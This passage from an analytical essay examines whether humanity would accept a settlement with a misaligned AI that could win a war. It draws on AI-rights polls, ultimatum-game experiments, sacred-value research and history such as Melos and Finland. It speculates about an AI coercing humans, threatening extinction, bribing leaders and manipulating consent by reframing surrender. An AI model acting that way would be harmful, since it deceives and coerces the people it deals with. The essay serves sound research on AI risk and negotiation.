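The two results are closer than they look, since 38 percent support leaves as many as 62 percent opposed. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) explain in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that the AIMS percentages leave out people with no opinion. The remaining gap is at least 10 points, and the mention of sentience probably accounts for some of it.

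Two other surveys asked about AI that can feel. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, asked 1,061 US adults which of nine groups include at least some "persons" whose interests the law should protect, and which should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. One group was sentient AI, "assuming its existence". Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked what rights an AI should have if the respondent was confident that it had subjective experience, which includes perceiving as well as feeling. About 340 people answered the question about autonomy, described as the right "to act freely and not be under the control of others".

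| Survey of US adults | What people would be granting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose poll reported by Teslo, 2026 | Legal rights for AI | 72% opposed |
| AIMS, 2023 | Legal rights for sentient AI | 38% in favor |
| Martínez and Winter, 2021 | Legal personhood for at least some sentient AI | 33% in favor |
| Martínez and Winter, 2021 | A right for sentient AI to sue in some cases | 35% in favor |
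| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Autonomy for AI with subjective experience | 33% in favor, 51% opposed |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Civil and political rights for such AI, such as voting | 36% in favor, 48% opposed |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Computing rights for such AI, such as access to energy | 49% in favor |

Calling the AI sentient settles a question people disagree about. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 17 percent of a nationally representative sample believed that sentient AIs already existed, 45 percent did not, and 38 percent weren't sure. The word "sentient" requires people to picture something that can suffer, when they might otherwise picture a chatbot and see nothing to protect.

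People seem more willing to sympathize with an AI they see as sentient than to give it power. In the AIMS survey, 71 percent agreed that sentient AI deserves respectful treatment, almost twice as many as supported legal rights for it. Lima (2020) asked 1,270 online users about 11 possible rights for AI and robots, and they rejected most of them but favored protection from cruelty. Even when people were confident that an AI could feel, only a third would free it from human control. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes experiments that separated an AI's autonomy from its sentience because people react differently to the two.

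Many people would prefer that the question never arise. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 66 percent of respondents with an opinion supported banning the development of sentient AI.

The public's answers about sentient AI may be less relevant to a settlement. A misaligned AI might feel nothing, and humans would be bargaining with it because it was dangerous. Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs contract and property rights for that reason, to give them a stake in peace. People who think an AI deserves no rights might still grant it some for their own safety.

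Corporations are an encouraging precedent for giving AI legal standing. Martínez and Winter's respondents rated how much the law should protect corporations at 48 out of 100, and sentient AI at 50. Yet 67 percent would let corporations sue, compared with 35 percent for sentient AI. So people can accept legal standing for something they don't especially want to protect, though it probably helps that corporations already have it.

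The public is much more supportive of giving AI duties than rights. Strong majorities told Dreksler and colleagues that an AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions and behave honestly and fairly. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 65 percent agreed that generative AI should be responsible for the consequences of its decisions. A court couldn't make an AI pay damages unless the AI owned something, so a proposal that presented AI property as a way to enforce duties might win more support than one that asked for rights alone.

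The 49 percent support for computing rights is more worrying, because people may be ready to give away what matters most to their bargaining position when it doesn't sound like power. These rights include maintenance and access to energy, which respondents may have seen as basic care, but they also include self-development. Goldstein expects self-improvement to be one of the hardest subjects to compromise on. Far fewer people supported civil and political rights, although a vote would add little to the strength of an AI that could already win a war. Among AI researchers who answered the same questions, 35 percent supported computing rights.

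How researchers recruit people also affects the answers. Martínez and Winter found their respondents through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 Prolific users and to a more representative sample of 1,099 adults. The Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI, even after controlling for demographic differences. Martínez and Winter may therefore have underestimated support for AI rights. But the reported gap on banning sentient AI was 9 points, and an error of that size would not turn their 33 percent into a majority.

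There is much less evidence from other countries. Martínez and Winter cite earlier research in which a minority favored legal rights for robots in Japan, China and Thailand. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, warns against generalizing because attitudes can differ a lot between cultures. A settlement would also bind the roughly 96 percent of people who live outside the United States.

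### Refusing when refusal is free

In all these surveys, people could say no and keep everything they had, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would accept if they were likely to lose everything by refusing. The three siblings from the earlier example would refuse to sell their house to a stranger for a tenth of its value, but they might decide differently if the stranger were likely to win the whole house in court.

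Suppose a woman values extinction at 0, a future in which humans keep everything at 1, today's world at 0.6, and a comfortable life under a ruling AI at 0.3. She would tell Blue Rose that she didn't want to live in a world run by AI. But if an AI had a 90 percent chance of winning a war and would kill everyone if it won, fighting would be worth only 0.1 to her, so she should accept its rule. If the odds were even, fighting would be worth 0.5, so she should fight.

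The pollster learns from her answer only that she values life under AI less than whatever she compared it with, which was probably the present. A pollster would have to know that she valued life under AI at less than 0.1 to predict that she would refuse a deal at those first odds. Many of the 59 percent who rejected a world run by superintelligent AI could be like her.

The other 41 percent's answers are also hard to interpret. Some may have been unsure, and those who liked the idea were thinking of a future that AI companies hope for. They might accept rule by a benevolent AI but fight a hostile one. Adding a threat to the question could therefore make some people more willing to give in and others less, and existing polls don't show which effect is larger.

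The closest thing to a poll about dividing resources with AI is one about dividing the gains from AI among humans. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a survey in which Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Respondents thought people should share the gains broadly and equally. This suggests that they might care how the human share is divided as well as how large it is. For example, they might find one percent of the universe much harder to accept if most of it went to the shareholders of the company that signed the deal.

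Many people also seem to hold their opinions about AI lightly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Perhaps those who thought extinction likely expected it to be far off, saw nothing they could do about it, or didn't believe it in the way they believe that their rent is due. In that last case, if a pollster tells them that an AI has a 90 percent chance of winning, their answer may differ from the one they would give if they were really afraid.

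Some opinions have also changed quickly. In late 2024, Rutgers University researchers found that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent for Democrats and 56 percent for Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed. If trust in AI follows party loyalty this closely, the popularity of a settlement could depend on which party negotiated it.

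People also know less about AI than they think. The same researchers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and they got 48 percent right on average, slightly worse than chance. Among people who use AI every day, 82 percent said they understood the basics, but they scored only 49 percent. In an October survey report, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under half of Americans could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans, which people would need to do when deciding whether to trust an AI's promise.

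The Blue Rose figures deserve some extra caution because ITIF, a technology policy think tank, criticized an earlier AI survey by the firm in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). Blue Rose led with the 69 percent of Americans who thought superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful" and gave little prominence to an almost even split between optimists (44 percent) and pessimists (41 percent). It also tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF considers baseless.

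These complaints are mostly about presentation and don't make the newer numbers wrong. The university surveys also found that few people trusted AI to decide without supervision, so the evidence for a broad preference for human control doesn't depend on Blue Rose, though the exact size of the majority against living under superintelligent AI does.

### A question that would find the limit

No published survey appears to have asked people to choose between conceding to an AI and risking a fight with it. AI Impacts, a research group, keeps a catalogue of US polls that includes questions about whether people support developing advanced AI and how they expect it to turn out. In one poll, 12 percent expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction. These answers help indicate how much people fear AI, but not what they would give up to avoid the danger.

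Health economists have a method that would work here, called the standard gamble. To learn how bad an illness is, they ask patients to choose between living with it and taking a treatment that will either cure or kill them. The riskier the treatment a patient would accept, the worse the illness must be for that patient. A pollster could put the same kind of choice about AI:

> An AI system has goals that conflict with ours. If humans fight it, they have a 50 percent chance of winning and keeping everything. If they lose, everyone dies. The AI offers a permanent agreement under which humans would keep the Earth and govern it themselves, and the AI would take the rest of the universe. Inspectors are certain that the AI would keep the agreement. Should humans accept it or fight?

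A person who accepts would then hear the same question with a 75 percent chance of winning, and a person who refuses would hear it with 25 percent. Each question would halve the remaining range, so four would locate the point at which someone switches to within about 6 percentage points. Someone who starts to prefer fighting when humans have a 30 percent chance of winning values the agreement at 0.3.

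The pollster would find the reservation point by holding the odds fixed and changing the offer. Suppose humans had a 10 percent chance of winning and the AI offered them 4,100 galaxies, about a millionth of those within reach. People on the steep curve should accept, since a millionth is worth 0.5 to them, while people who value all resources equally should fight. The pollster could then raise the offer for those who refused and lower it for those who accepted. Concrete descriptions such as "the Earth" or "four galaxies" would probably work better than percentages.

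The terms should vary in other ways too. Some respondents could hear that humans would keep their own governments, and others that humans would live in luxury without any say. Defeat could mean death or a comfortable life without power, and the AI could be certain to keep its word or have only an even chance of doing so. These three choices make eight versions. A ninth group could hear the offer from an AI that could not take anything by force, which would resemble the existing polls. If 60 percent of that group refused but only 25 percent of the threatened groups did, the threat would explain the difference. With as many respondents as the Rutgers survey, each group would have about 570 people, giving a margin of error of around 4 points in a random sample.

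Many people might not accept the question's premise. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, about 42 percent agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". YouGov had a similar problem when it asked about human extinction, so it redesigned its poll to avoid presuming the danger. It listed AI alongside eight other possible causes and skipped the question about concern for anyone who had said extinction by AI was impossible.

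A pollster studying settlements could start the same way, but should keep the respondents who find the scenario impossible. They might be the most likely to reject a real offer, like the leaders Goldstein worries about, who don't see an AI as someone they can bargain with.

Saying in a survey that you would fight also puts nobody's life at risk. Respondents might say it because they like to think of themselves as people who would fight, but give way if the danger were real. Pollsters could ask again after a few weeks, or after respondents had heard arguments from both sides. If many people changed their minds, their first answers would be a poor guide to what they would do.

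Some respondents might refuse even if humans had no chance of winning. Under the formula, that makes sense only if they consider the agreement worse than extinction, so the pollster should ask whether they do. If they say no and still refuse, they aren't weighing outcomes the way the formula assumes.

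## Why people reject unfair offers and refuse some trades altogether

Someone who would refuse an AI's terms even with no hope of winning may care how an offer treats people as well as what it leaves them. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Most players are strangers who won't bargain with each other again, so refusing is unlikely to win them better offers later, and a player who cared only about money would accept even a cent.

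Real players often reject low offers in the ultimatum game. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40 percent of the money and responders refused 16 percent of offers. Refusals were rare because most offers were generous. In rich Western countries, according to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, responders refuse about half of all offers below 20 percent but almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent.

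By that standard, the 12 percent that an AI with a 90 percent chance of winning might offer is insulting, even though people who care only about outcomes should accept it.

Ideas of fairness vary between societies. In an experiment described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of the Kenyan farmers refused offers of 30 percent. Ideas of fairness also vary between individuals. The 63 people in *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers* refused 44 percent of the offers that gave them less than the proposer. The standard deviation was 33 percentage points, so some people must have accepted nearly all of these offers while others refused most of them.

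### When a year's income is at stake

The median sum in the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected was $10, so someone who refused a fifth of it gave up $2. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested what people would do if refusing meant giving up much more money. They ran the game in Indian villages and raised the stakes by a factor of 1,000, up to 20,000 rupees (about $410), which was a little more than an average year's income in the area.

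The experimenters wanted to see how people respond to low offers, so they sent proposers a message telling them that the rational choice was the lowest possible positive offer, as Novakova and Flegr (2013) explain in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth*. Almost all proposers then offered less than 30 percent. At the highest stakes, responders refused only one offer in 24, according to a summary of the experiment, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015). A villager who refused an offer of 20 percent at those stakes would have given up about two and a half months' income.

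But when the sum was about a month's income, villagers still refused more than a quarter of offers. The refusal rate fell steeply to one in 24 at the highest stakes. With only 24 decisions, the true rate there could be anywhere from almost zero to about 21 percent.

Results from other experiments differ on how much stakes matter. Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, used stakes of up to three times Indonesian participants' monthly spending and found them as willing to refuse a given percentage as at low stakes. Oosterbeek and colleagues, who cite a later version of the same research, list it among the studies in which people refused less often as stakes rose. In *Money talks*, a brain-imaging experiment, people refused 56 percent of unfair offers at low stakes and 38 percent at high stakes.

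Novakova and Flegr tested the widest range of stakes, but the money was hypothetical. They asked 524 biology students in Prague for the smallest share they would accept of sums from about $1 to about $10,000. The average fell from 42 percent to 30 percent, or about 3 points for every tenfold increase in the sum. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at around $160 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. The reachable universe is presumably worth more than that, but extrapolating from students' answers about hypothetical money is a poor guide to how they would bargain for it.

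Still, the Indian result gives some reason to expect that most people would accept a small share if refusing would probably kill them, since they would have even more to lose than the villagers. The same percentage also seems easier to accept when the absolute amount is large, so people might accept 4,100 galaxies more readily than "a millionth of the universe", although the two offers are the same.

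Refusing would also be a weaker punishment against an AI. A player who refuses $2 out of $10 costs the proposer $8, which is everything the proposer hoped to get. An AI that could expect 88 percent of the future from a war, and that offered humans 10.4 percent, would lose less than 2 percent of its own share if they refused. People who refuse in order to punish would be risking their lives to do very little damage, though people who refuse because they can't bear to give in would still have a reason to refuse.

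People may be more likely to reject an AI's offer than a laboratory one. The experimenters supply the money, so a responder who gets $2 is $2 richer. An AI would be demanding things that people regard as already theirs, so they might feel robbed rather than just underpaid. The offers in India were also fractions that a person can picture, such as a tenth or a fifth. We can only guess how people would respond to one part in nine million, the minimum for someone on the steep curve.

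### Offers from machines

People are more willing to accept an unfair offer from a computer than from a person. Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 people while they responded to offers to split $10. Each played ten rounds with people they had met beforehand and ten with a computer. The experimenters secretly set the human offers to match the computer's. Participants refused offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. Unfair human offers also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, and participants with the strongest response there refused the most offers.

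*Money talks* found the same pattern. Counting fair and unfair offers together, people refused 34 percent from humans and 18 percent from computers.

These computers had nothing to gain, so refusing their offers punished nobody. In *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan*, for example, the researchers told participants that the computer's winnings would go back into the laboratory's funds. A misaligned AI would keep its share and use it for purposes that people might hate, so their willingness to accept unfair offers from a laboratory computer is weak evidence that they would accept the AI's terms.

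Experimenters can't easily give a machine a real stake in the outcome, but they can let a person collect its winnings. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues tested this in *Ultimatum Bargaining*. People generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether or not they received an explanation of the algorithm, but they were more willing to give up money when a human benefited from the algorithm's earnings. They could have given up money by making more generous offers or by refusing more of the offers they received, so the result shows that people care who gets the money, but not that they get angrier when a human does. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI*, use a similar condition in a longer game where people and an AI agent take turns making offers.

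People also seem to think that an AI deserves less. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri had 2,234 people bargain over 12 points in groups of three. Any two players could agree to divide the points between themselves. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. When players labelled as human faced one "human" and one "AI", they initially offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 percent less per round. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person.

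Two players in that game could leave the third with nothing, but humans couldn't do that to a dominant AI, which would be making the offers. People who already believed that an AI deserves less than a person would find it especially hard to accept that it should get nearly everything.

Treiman, Ho and Kool found in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* that some players in the ultimatum game also gave up money to teach an AI to be fair, when their choices would train it. This motive might make people tougher with early AI systems, which developers can still retrain, but it gives them no reason to refuse the final offer of an AI that has finished learning from them.

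How angry people would be at an AI's offer may therefore depend on whether they see the AI as a machine following its program or as an opponent taking advantage of them. An AI that threatened war, argued over terms and planned to keep the winnings would probably look like an opponent.

### Trades that money makes worse

Players who refuse $2 might well accept $4, but people refuse some trades no matter how much they are offered. Most parents would not sell a child for any sum, and a buyer who kept raising the bid would disgust them. Psychologists use the term "sacred value" for something people refuse to trade for any amount of material goods, whether or not it has anything to do with religion.

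The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls an exchange of a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars to save a five-year-old boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. They were outraged if he kept the money. Even when he saved the boy, they thought less of him if he had taken a long time to decide.

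In another version, the administrator had only one liver and had to choose which of two dying children would receive it. Tetlock calls this a tragic trade-off because both options involve a sacred value. In this case, participants thought better of an administrator who took longer to decide.

In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki published experiments that applied these ideas to a real conflict. They questioned 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal in which their own side gave up something many of them held sacred, such as land for the settlers or the right of return for the refugees. The three versions have rough equivalents in a settlement with an AI.

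| Version of the deal | What it involved in the experiments | A similar offer from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | One side gives up something sacred in exchange for peace | Humans give up self-rule in exchange for peace |
| Taboo with an incentive | The same, plus a material benefit such as money | The same, plus a life of luxury |
| Tragic | The same as the first, but the other side also gives up something it holds sacred | The same as the first, but the AI also gives up something central to its goals |

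The incentive added in the second deal increased anger and support for violence among people who treated the issue as sacred, although someone who only wanted more would prefer that deal to the first. The third version reduced opposition among those who held the issue sacred. For example, settlers were less hostile to giving up land if Palestinians would also give up the right of return, even though nobody offered the settlers any money.

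The participants were responding to hypothetical agreements, and some might have accepted a real one despite their anger. But their communities had lived with the conflict for decades, so their answers are better evidence of how people respond when the stakes are high than a student's refusal of $2.

### Is self-rule sacred?

No experiment appears to have tested whether people treat human self-rule as a sacred value. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want it, but that doesn't show they would refuse to trade it away. A better test is whether they would refuse however large the benefits. The closest poll result is that a quarter of Eom and colleagues' respondents agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. Those respondents were judging the creation of AI, and might feel differently about living under it once it existed.

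People have sometimes traded self-rule for material help. In 1934 Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion close to bankruptcy, gave up its parliament in return for financial support from Britain, and an appointed commission ran it for the next 15 years. Unlike a permanent settlement with an AI, this arrangement left humans in charge, and Newfoundlanders expected to regain self-government once they could support themselves financially.

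Tetlock also doubts that all sacred values are as absolute as people claim. Resources are limited, so hospitals and governments put a price on lives, and the public often accepts this if somebody describes it more favorably. People would object less to the administrator keeping the million dollars if he explained that it would save other children.

A threat from an AI could reframe the trade in the same way. "Give up your government and you will live in luxury" offers comfort in exchange for self-rule, which is a taboo trade if self-rule is sacred. "Give up your government or your children will die" sets one sacred value against another. People disgusted by the first offer might agonize over the second and accept it, though others might refuse it more fiercely because it is extortion.

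In the bargaining formula, people who hold self-rule sacred value living under an AI's rule less than fighting it, however comfortable that life would be. An AI could not win their consent by raising everyone's income, and trying might make them angrier. It would do better to leave them their own governments on Earth and take the other stars, since many of them may not regard distant galaxies as sacred. That treaty could give the AI far more resources than one in which it ruled humans and supported them lavishly. The AI would accept it only if it wanted resources more than control and felt safe with a human government that might build a rival AI.

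Symbolic concessions would be harder for an AI to make. The settlers could believe that Palestinians were giving up something precious because they held land sacred too. If an AI that wanted paperclips promised to make fewer of them, people would probably see that as a better deal rather than a sacrifice. An apology might look like manipulation, and people would have good reason to worry, because an AI that understood these experiments could leave out the money, describe surrender as a sacrifice for the children, and win consent to terms no better than before.

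### From single players to all of humanity

A responder in the ultimatum game decides alone and for herself. Oosterbeek and colleagues left out experiments in which groups decided. One of the few group experiments, published by Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv in 1998, suggests that groups are more businesslike. Teams of three offered less than individuals did and seemed willing to accept less. A small team of negotiators might therefore accept terms that most of its members would have refused alone.

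Voters in a referendum could be more willing to reject an offer. An Indian villager who refused an offer at the highest stakes knew exactly how much money she was giving up. One voter among billions knows that her vote almost certainly won't decide the result, so she can vote out of anger at almost no risk to herself. If enough people do that, they could choose a war that few of them would have chosen alone.

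The voting rule could matter as much as psychology. Suppose 12 governments each have a one-in-24 chance of refusing, the same rate as the villagers at the highest stakes, and decide independently. If any government can veto the deal, there is a 40 percent chance that it will be rejected. If the majority decides, rejection is almost impossible.

Laboratory players also decide within seconds or minutes. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel reported in 2011 that responders accepted fewer than 20 percent of low offers when they answered at once, but 60 to 80 percent when they had to wait about ten minutes. Negotiations over the future would presumably last longer, and much of the anger seen in these experiments might fade before anyone signed. Sacred values may not fade in the same way, because they aren't a reaction to a momentary insult.

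The ultimatum game ends after one answer, but an AI that was in no hurry to fight could ask again. Humans who refused one year might accept the next, and they would only have to accept a permanent settlement once. Even if they had a 90 percent chance of refusing each offer, and each decision was independent, the chance of refusing ten in a row would be only about 35 percent.

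## Why weaker states fight wars they expect to lose

In 416 BC Athens landed more than 3,000 soldiers on Melos, a small island that had stayed neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. The Athenian envoys told the Melians to join their empire and pay tribute, or be destroyed. The historian Thucydides, who presents the negotiation as a dialogue, has the envoys argue that surrender would suit both sides. The Melians would escape destruction, and Athens would gain an intact city instead of a ruined one. In Fearon's model, too, a peaceful division avoids the losses of war.

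The Melians offered to stay neutral and friendly, but would not give up in a moment a freedom that had lasted 700 years. They trusted the gods to favor a just cause, and thought that fighting left some hope while surrender left none. They also expected help from Sparta, which had founded their city. TheCollector's *Does Might Make Right?* quotes them calling the Spartans "bound, if only for very shame, to come to the aid of their kindred".

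No Spartans came. Melos held out into the winter and then surrendered. The Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and sent 500 colonists to take over the island.

Thucydides probably composed much of the dialogue himself, so the Melians' real reasons are uncertain. The Athenians' reasons for talking are easier to guess. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025) points out that the Athenians were trying to influence what other states did when they made arguments about how power works. An AI that told humans its victory was inevitable would have the same motive, whether or not the claim was true.

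### How often threats fail

Other weak states have refused a stronger state's demands, as Melos did. Allen and Fordham (2011), in *From Melos to Baghdad*, tested several explanations for such refusals on two large databases of international disputes and crises. Two stood out. Weaker states may doubt that the stronger state will carry out its threat, and they may place special importance on their sovereignty and territory.

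*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded a material change from another, such as giving up land, and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied fully in 87 cases (41 percent), and stronger states got full compliance less often than weaker ones.

| State making the threat | Number of threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
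| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more than the target | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Mobilized or displayed its forces | 162 | 50% |
| Did not mobilize or display its forces | 48 | 13% |

These comparisons don't control for other factors, and they leave out the demands that states accept quietly. The data only include demands backed by an explicit threat. Suppose a powerful state makes 100 demands, and its neighbors accept 80 of them before anyone mentions force. It threatens war over the other 20 and gets its way in 8. The data would show a success rate of 40 percent, although the neighbors gave in 88 times out of 100. This distortion is probably worst for the strongest states, because their neighbors don't need to hear a threat before giving in. So the table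 is poor evidence that weak states usually refuse, but it does show that many still refuse after a much stronger state has openly threatened them.

Powerful states' threats may also fail because, as Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, military power tempts them to make riskier demands. The same could be true of an AI with a 90 percent chance of winning a war against humans. Suppose the AI knows only that the war would do humans damage worth between 0 and 10 percent of everything at stake, with every amount equally likely. Humans who value each unit of resources equally will concede up to 90 percent plus the damage they expect from the war. If the war would do the AI damage worth 5 percent, it does best on average by demanding 92.5 percent, which humans would refuse a quarter of the time. If the war would do the AI no damage, it does best by demanding 95 percent, which they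 would refuse half the time. War is therefore more likely in this example when it would do the AI less damage.

### Demands that threaten survival

Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* lists 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1950 to 2011. American leaders tried coercion in 23 of them, and the weaker side resisted in about half. Threats without violence failed in 13 of 19 cases.

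Haun argues that a weak state will resist a demand that endangers its survival or that of its rulers for as long as it can, because no believable threat is worse than agreeing to its own end. From 1992 to 1995, the Bosnian Serbs rejected every peace deal that required them to give up land, and conceded their western territory only after losing it. By contrast, Syria called off its invasion of Jordan within days in 1970. Leaving Jordan didn't endanger the Syrian state, but losing its air force to Israel might have.

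This is another reason to expect that people would give up distant stars more readily than their own governments. Sechser's definitions also support this, because he counts only demands to change the status quo, which many scholars think are harder to enforce than demands to preserve it. Humans have never held another star, so an order to stay in the solar system would be closer to a demand to preserve the status quo, while an order to hand over armies or data centers would be a demand to change it.

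Haun admits that in rare cases states gave up parts of their homeland under threat. His examples are Czechoslovakia, which yielded to Germany, and the three Baltic states, which yielded to the Soviet Union. All four lost their independence within two years.

### Fear of the next demand

Czechoslovakia gave up its border region and most of its fortifications in October 1938. Hitler had called the region his last territorial claim in Europe. German troops occupied Prague in March 1939.

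A state that gives way therefore needs some assurance that it won't face another demand, as *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) explains. A threat works only if the target believes that refusing will bring punishment and that complying will not. The paper argues that a reputation for restraint makes it easier to believe that complying is safe. Great power makes it harder, since less stops the stronger side from making further demands. This is the commitment problem again, and an AI that had never held power would have no record of restraint.

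Haun doubts that worries about later demands explain most failures of American coercion. He thinks targets resisted because of the harm the current demand itself would do to them. These explanations are easy to separate when a great power wants a small concession, but hard to separate when it wants an army or an off-switch, because giving up either is dangerous mainly for what might follow.

States may also refuse a demand to deter other states from making their own. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) presents a model in which giving in once marks a state as an easy target. A challenger could compensate by demanding less or offering a payment, but strong challengers are bad at judging how large a concession is needed. Humans facing a single dominant AI would have no other challenger to deter, so this reason for refusing would mostly disappear. It would return if several powerful AIs could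 each see what the others had obtained.

### Hope of help, or of making victory too costly

The Melians hoped for an ally, but other weak states hope to outlast their enemy. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguin-Toft, 2001) opens with the 1974 boxing match in which Muhammad Ali leaned on the ropes, let the stronger George Foreman wear himself out hitting him, and knocked Foreman out in the eighth round. By Arreguin-Toft's count, the weaker side won almost 30 percent of the wars fought between very unequal opponents since 1800. It did best when it avoided the kind of fighting the stronger side was good at, for example by answering a conventional invasion with guerrilla war.

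A state that expects to lose every battle may still have good reason to fight, because it may be able to outlast its opponent. North Vietnam only had to keep fighting until Americans no longer thought the war was worth it. This strategy works against an opponent that has voters, casualties and other priorities. An AI that lost only replaceable machines and wanted the resources for billions of years would be very hard to wear down.

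### Gambling to avoid a loss

Fearon's proof that a deal always exists assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Most people avoid gambling over gains, but many will gamble to avoid a loss. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, yet 92 percent chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80 percent took the certain 3,000.

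In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to choices like these. They estimated that the typical person treats a 90 percent chance of a loss as if it were about 77 percent, and feels each further unit of loss slightly less than the one before. If such a person saw the whole future as already belonging to humanity, they would give up at most about 75 percent of it to avoid a 90 percent chance of losing everything. They would therefore insist on keeping at least about 25 percent, rather than the 10 percent calculated earlier, and could not reach a deal with an AI that would concede only 12 percent.

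The estimates come from choices about modest sums of money, and people might be much more cautious with their children's lives. The result also depends on what people think of as theirs. Someone who compares the offer with today's world might see no loss in a treaty that left humans the Earth, while someone who had grown up expecting humans to settle the galaxy would see an enormous loss. So the same terms might be easier to accept before people have made plans to settle space.

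### Leaders with more to lose than their countries

A president who concedes may be out of office within months. If he fights on, he might win and keep his job, and a defeat that ruins the country would hurt him politically little more than surrender. If conceding would certainly end his presidency, fighting a war with a 10 percent chance of victory raises his chance of political survival from zero to 10 percent. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke analyzed this problem in 1994 under the name "gambling for resurrection".

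In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argues that the temptation to keep fighting a losing war is strongest for rulers in the middle of the range between democracy and dictatorship. A defeated democratic leader usually just loses office, and a dictator can often suppress the anger that follows a modest defeat. The rulers of a semi-repressive state such as imperial Germany could not suppress that anger, and they risked prison, exile or death after a small defeat as well as a large one. They therefore had no personal reason to settle for a small one. Goemans uses this to explain why Germany's war aims in the First World War grew as its prospects worsened.

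Saddam Hussein faced a similar choice in February 1991. After weeks of bombing, he accepted a Soviet plan that gave his army 21 days to leave Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush gave him 48 hours, which would have forced the army to abandon its heavy weapons and prepared defenses. Haun argues that Saddam fought a hopeless ground war because he feared this humiliation would set off a revolt at home. Shia and Kurdish Iraqis did revolt after the war.

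Leaders who refuse to surrender may not represent what their people want. The oligarchs who ran Melos would not let the Athenian envoys address the public, and the envoys said this was because the public might have been persuaded.

If an AI would kill everyone after winning, a leader would lose his office by conceding and probably his life by fighting, so fighting is a much worse gamble for him than it was for Germany's rulers. He would be tempted to fight, as they were, if he expected the AI to spare the defeated or a mob to kill him for conceding. An AI could also promise leaders safety or wealth, and they might then concede more than their people would.

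### Finland and the Baltic states

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union made similar demands of four small neighbors. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed to host Soviet military bases under treaties that promised to respect their sovereignty. Finland refused to trade a naval base at Hanko, several islands and a strip of land near Leningrad for a larger but emptier area further north.

The Finns made counteroffers, and the Soviets tried to find out how much the Finns would concede. Sechser writes in his chapter on coercion that the Soviet negotiators at one point kept pointing to a map and asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" Finland hoped for support from Germany, Sweden or the Western powers, but had no firm promise from any of them. Germany had already secretly agreed that Finland belonged to the Soviet sphere of influence.

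The Red Army attacked on November 30, and Finland asked for peace more than three months later. It gave up about a tenth of its territory, far more than the Soviets had first demanded, and over 400,000 Finns had to leave their homes. About 25,000 Finns and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died.

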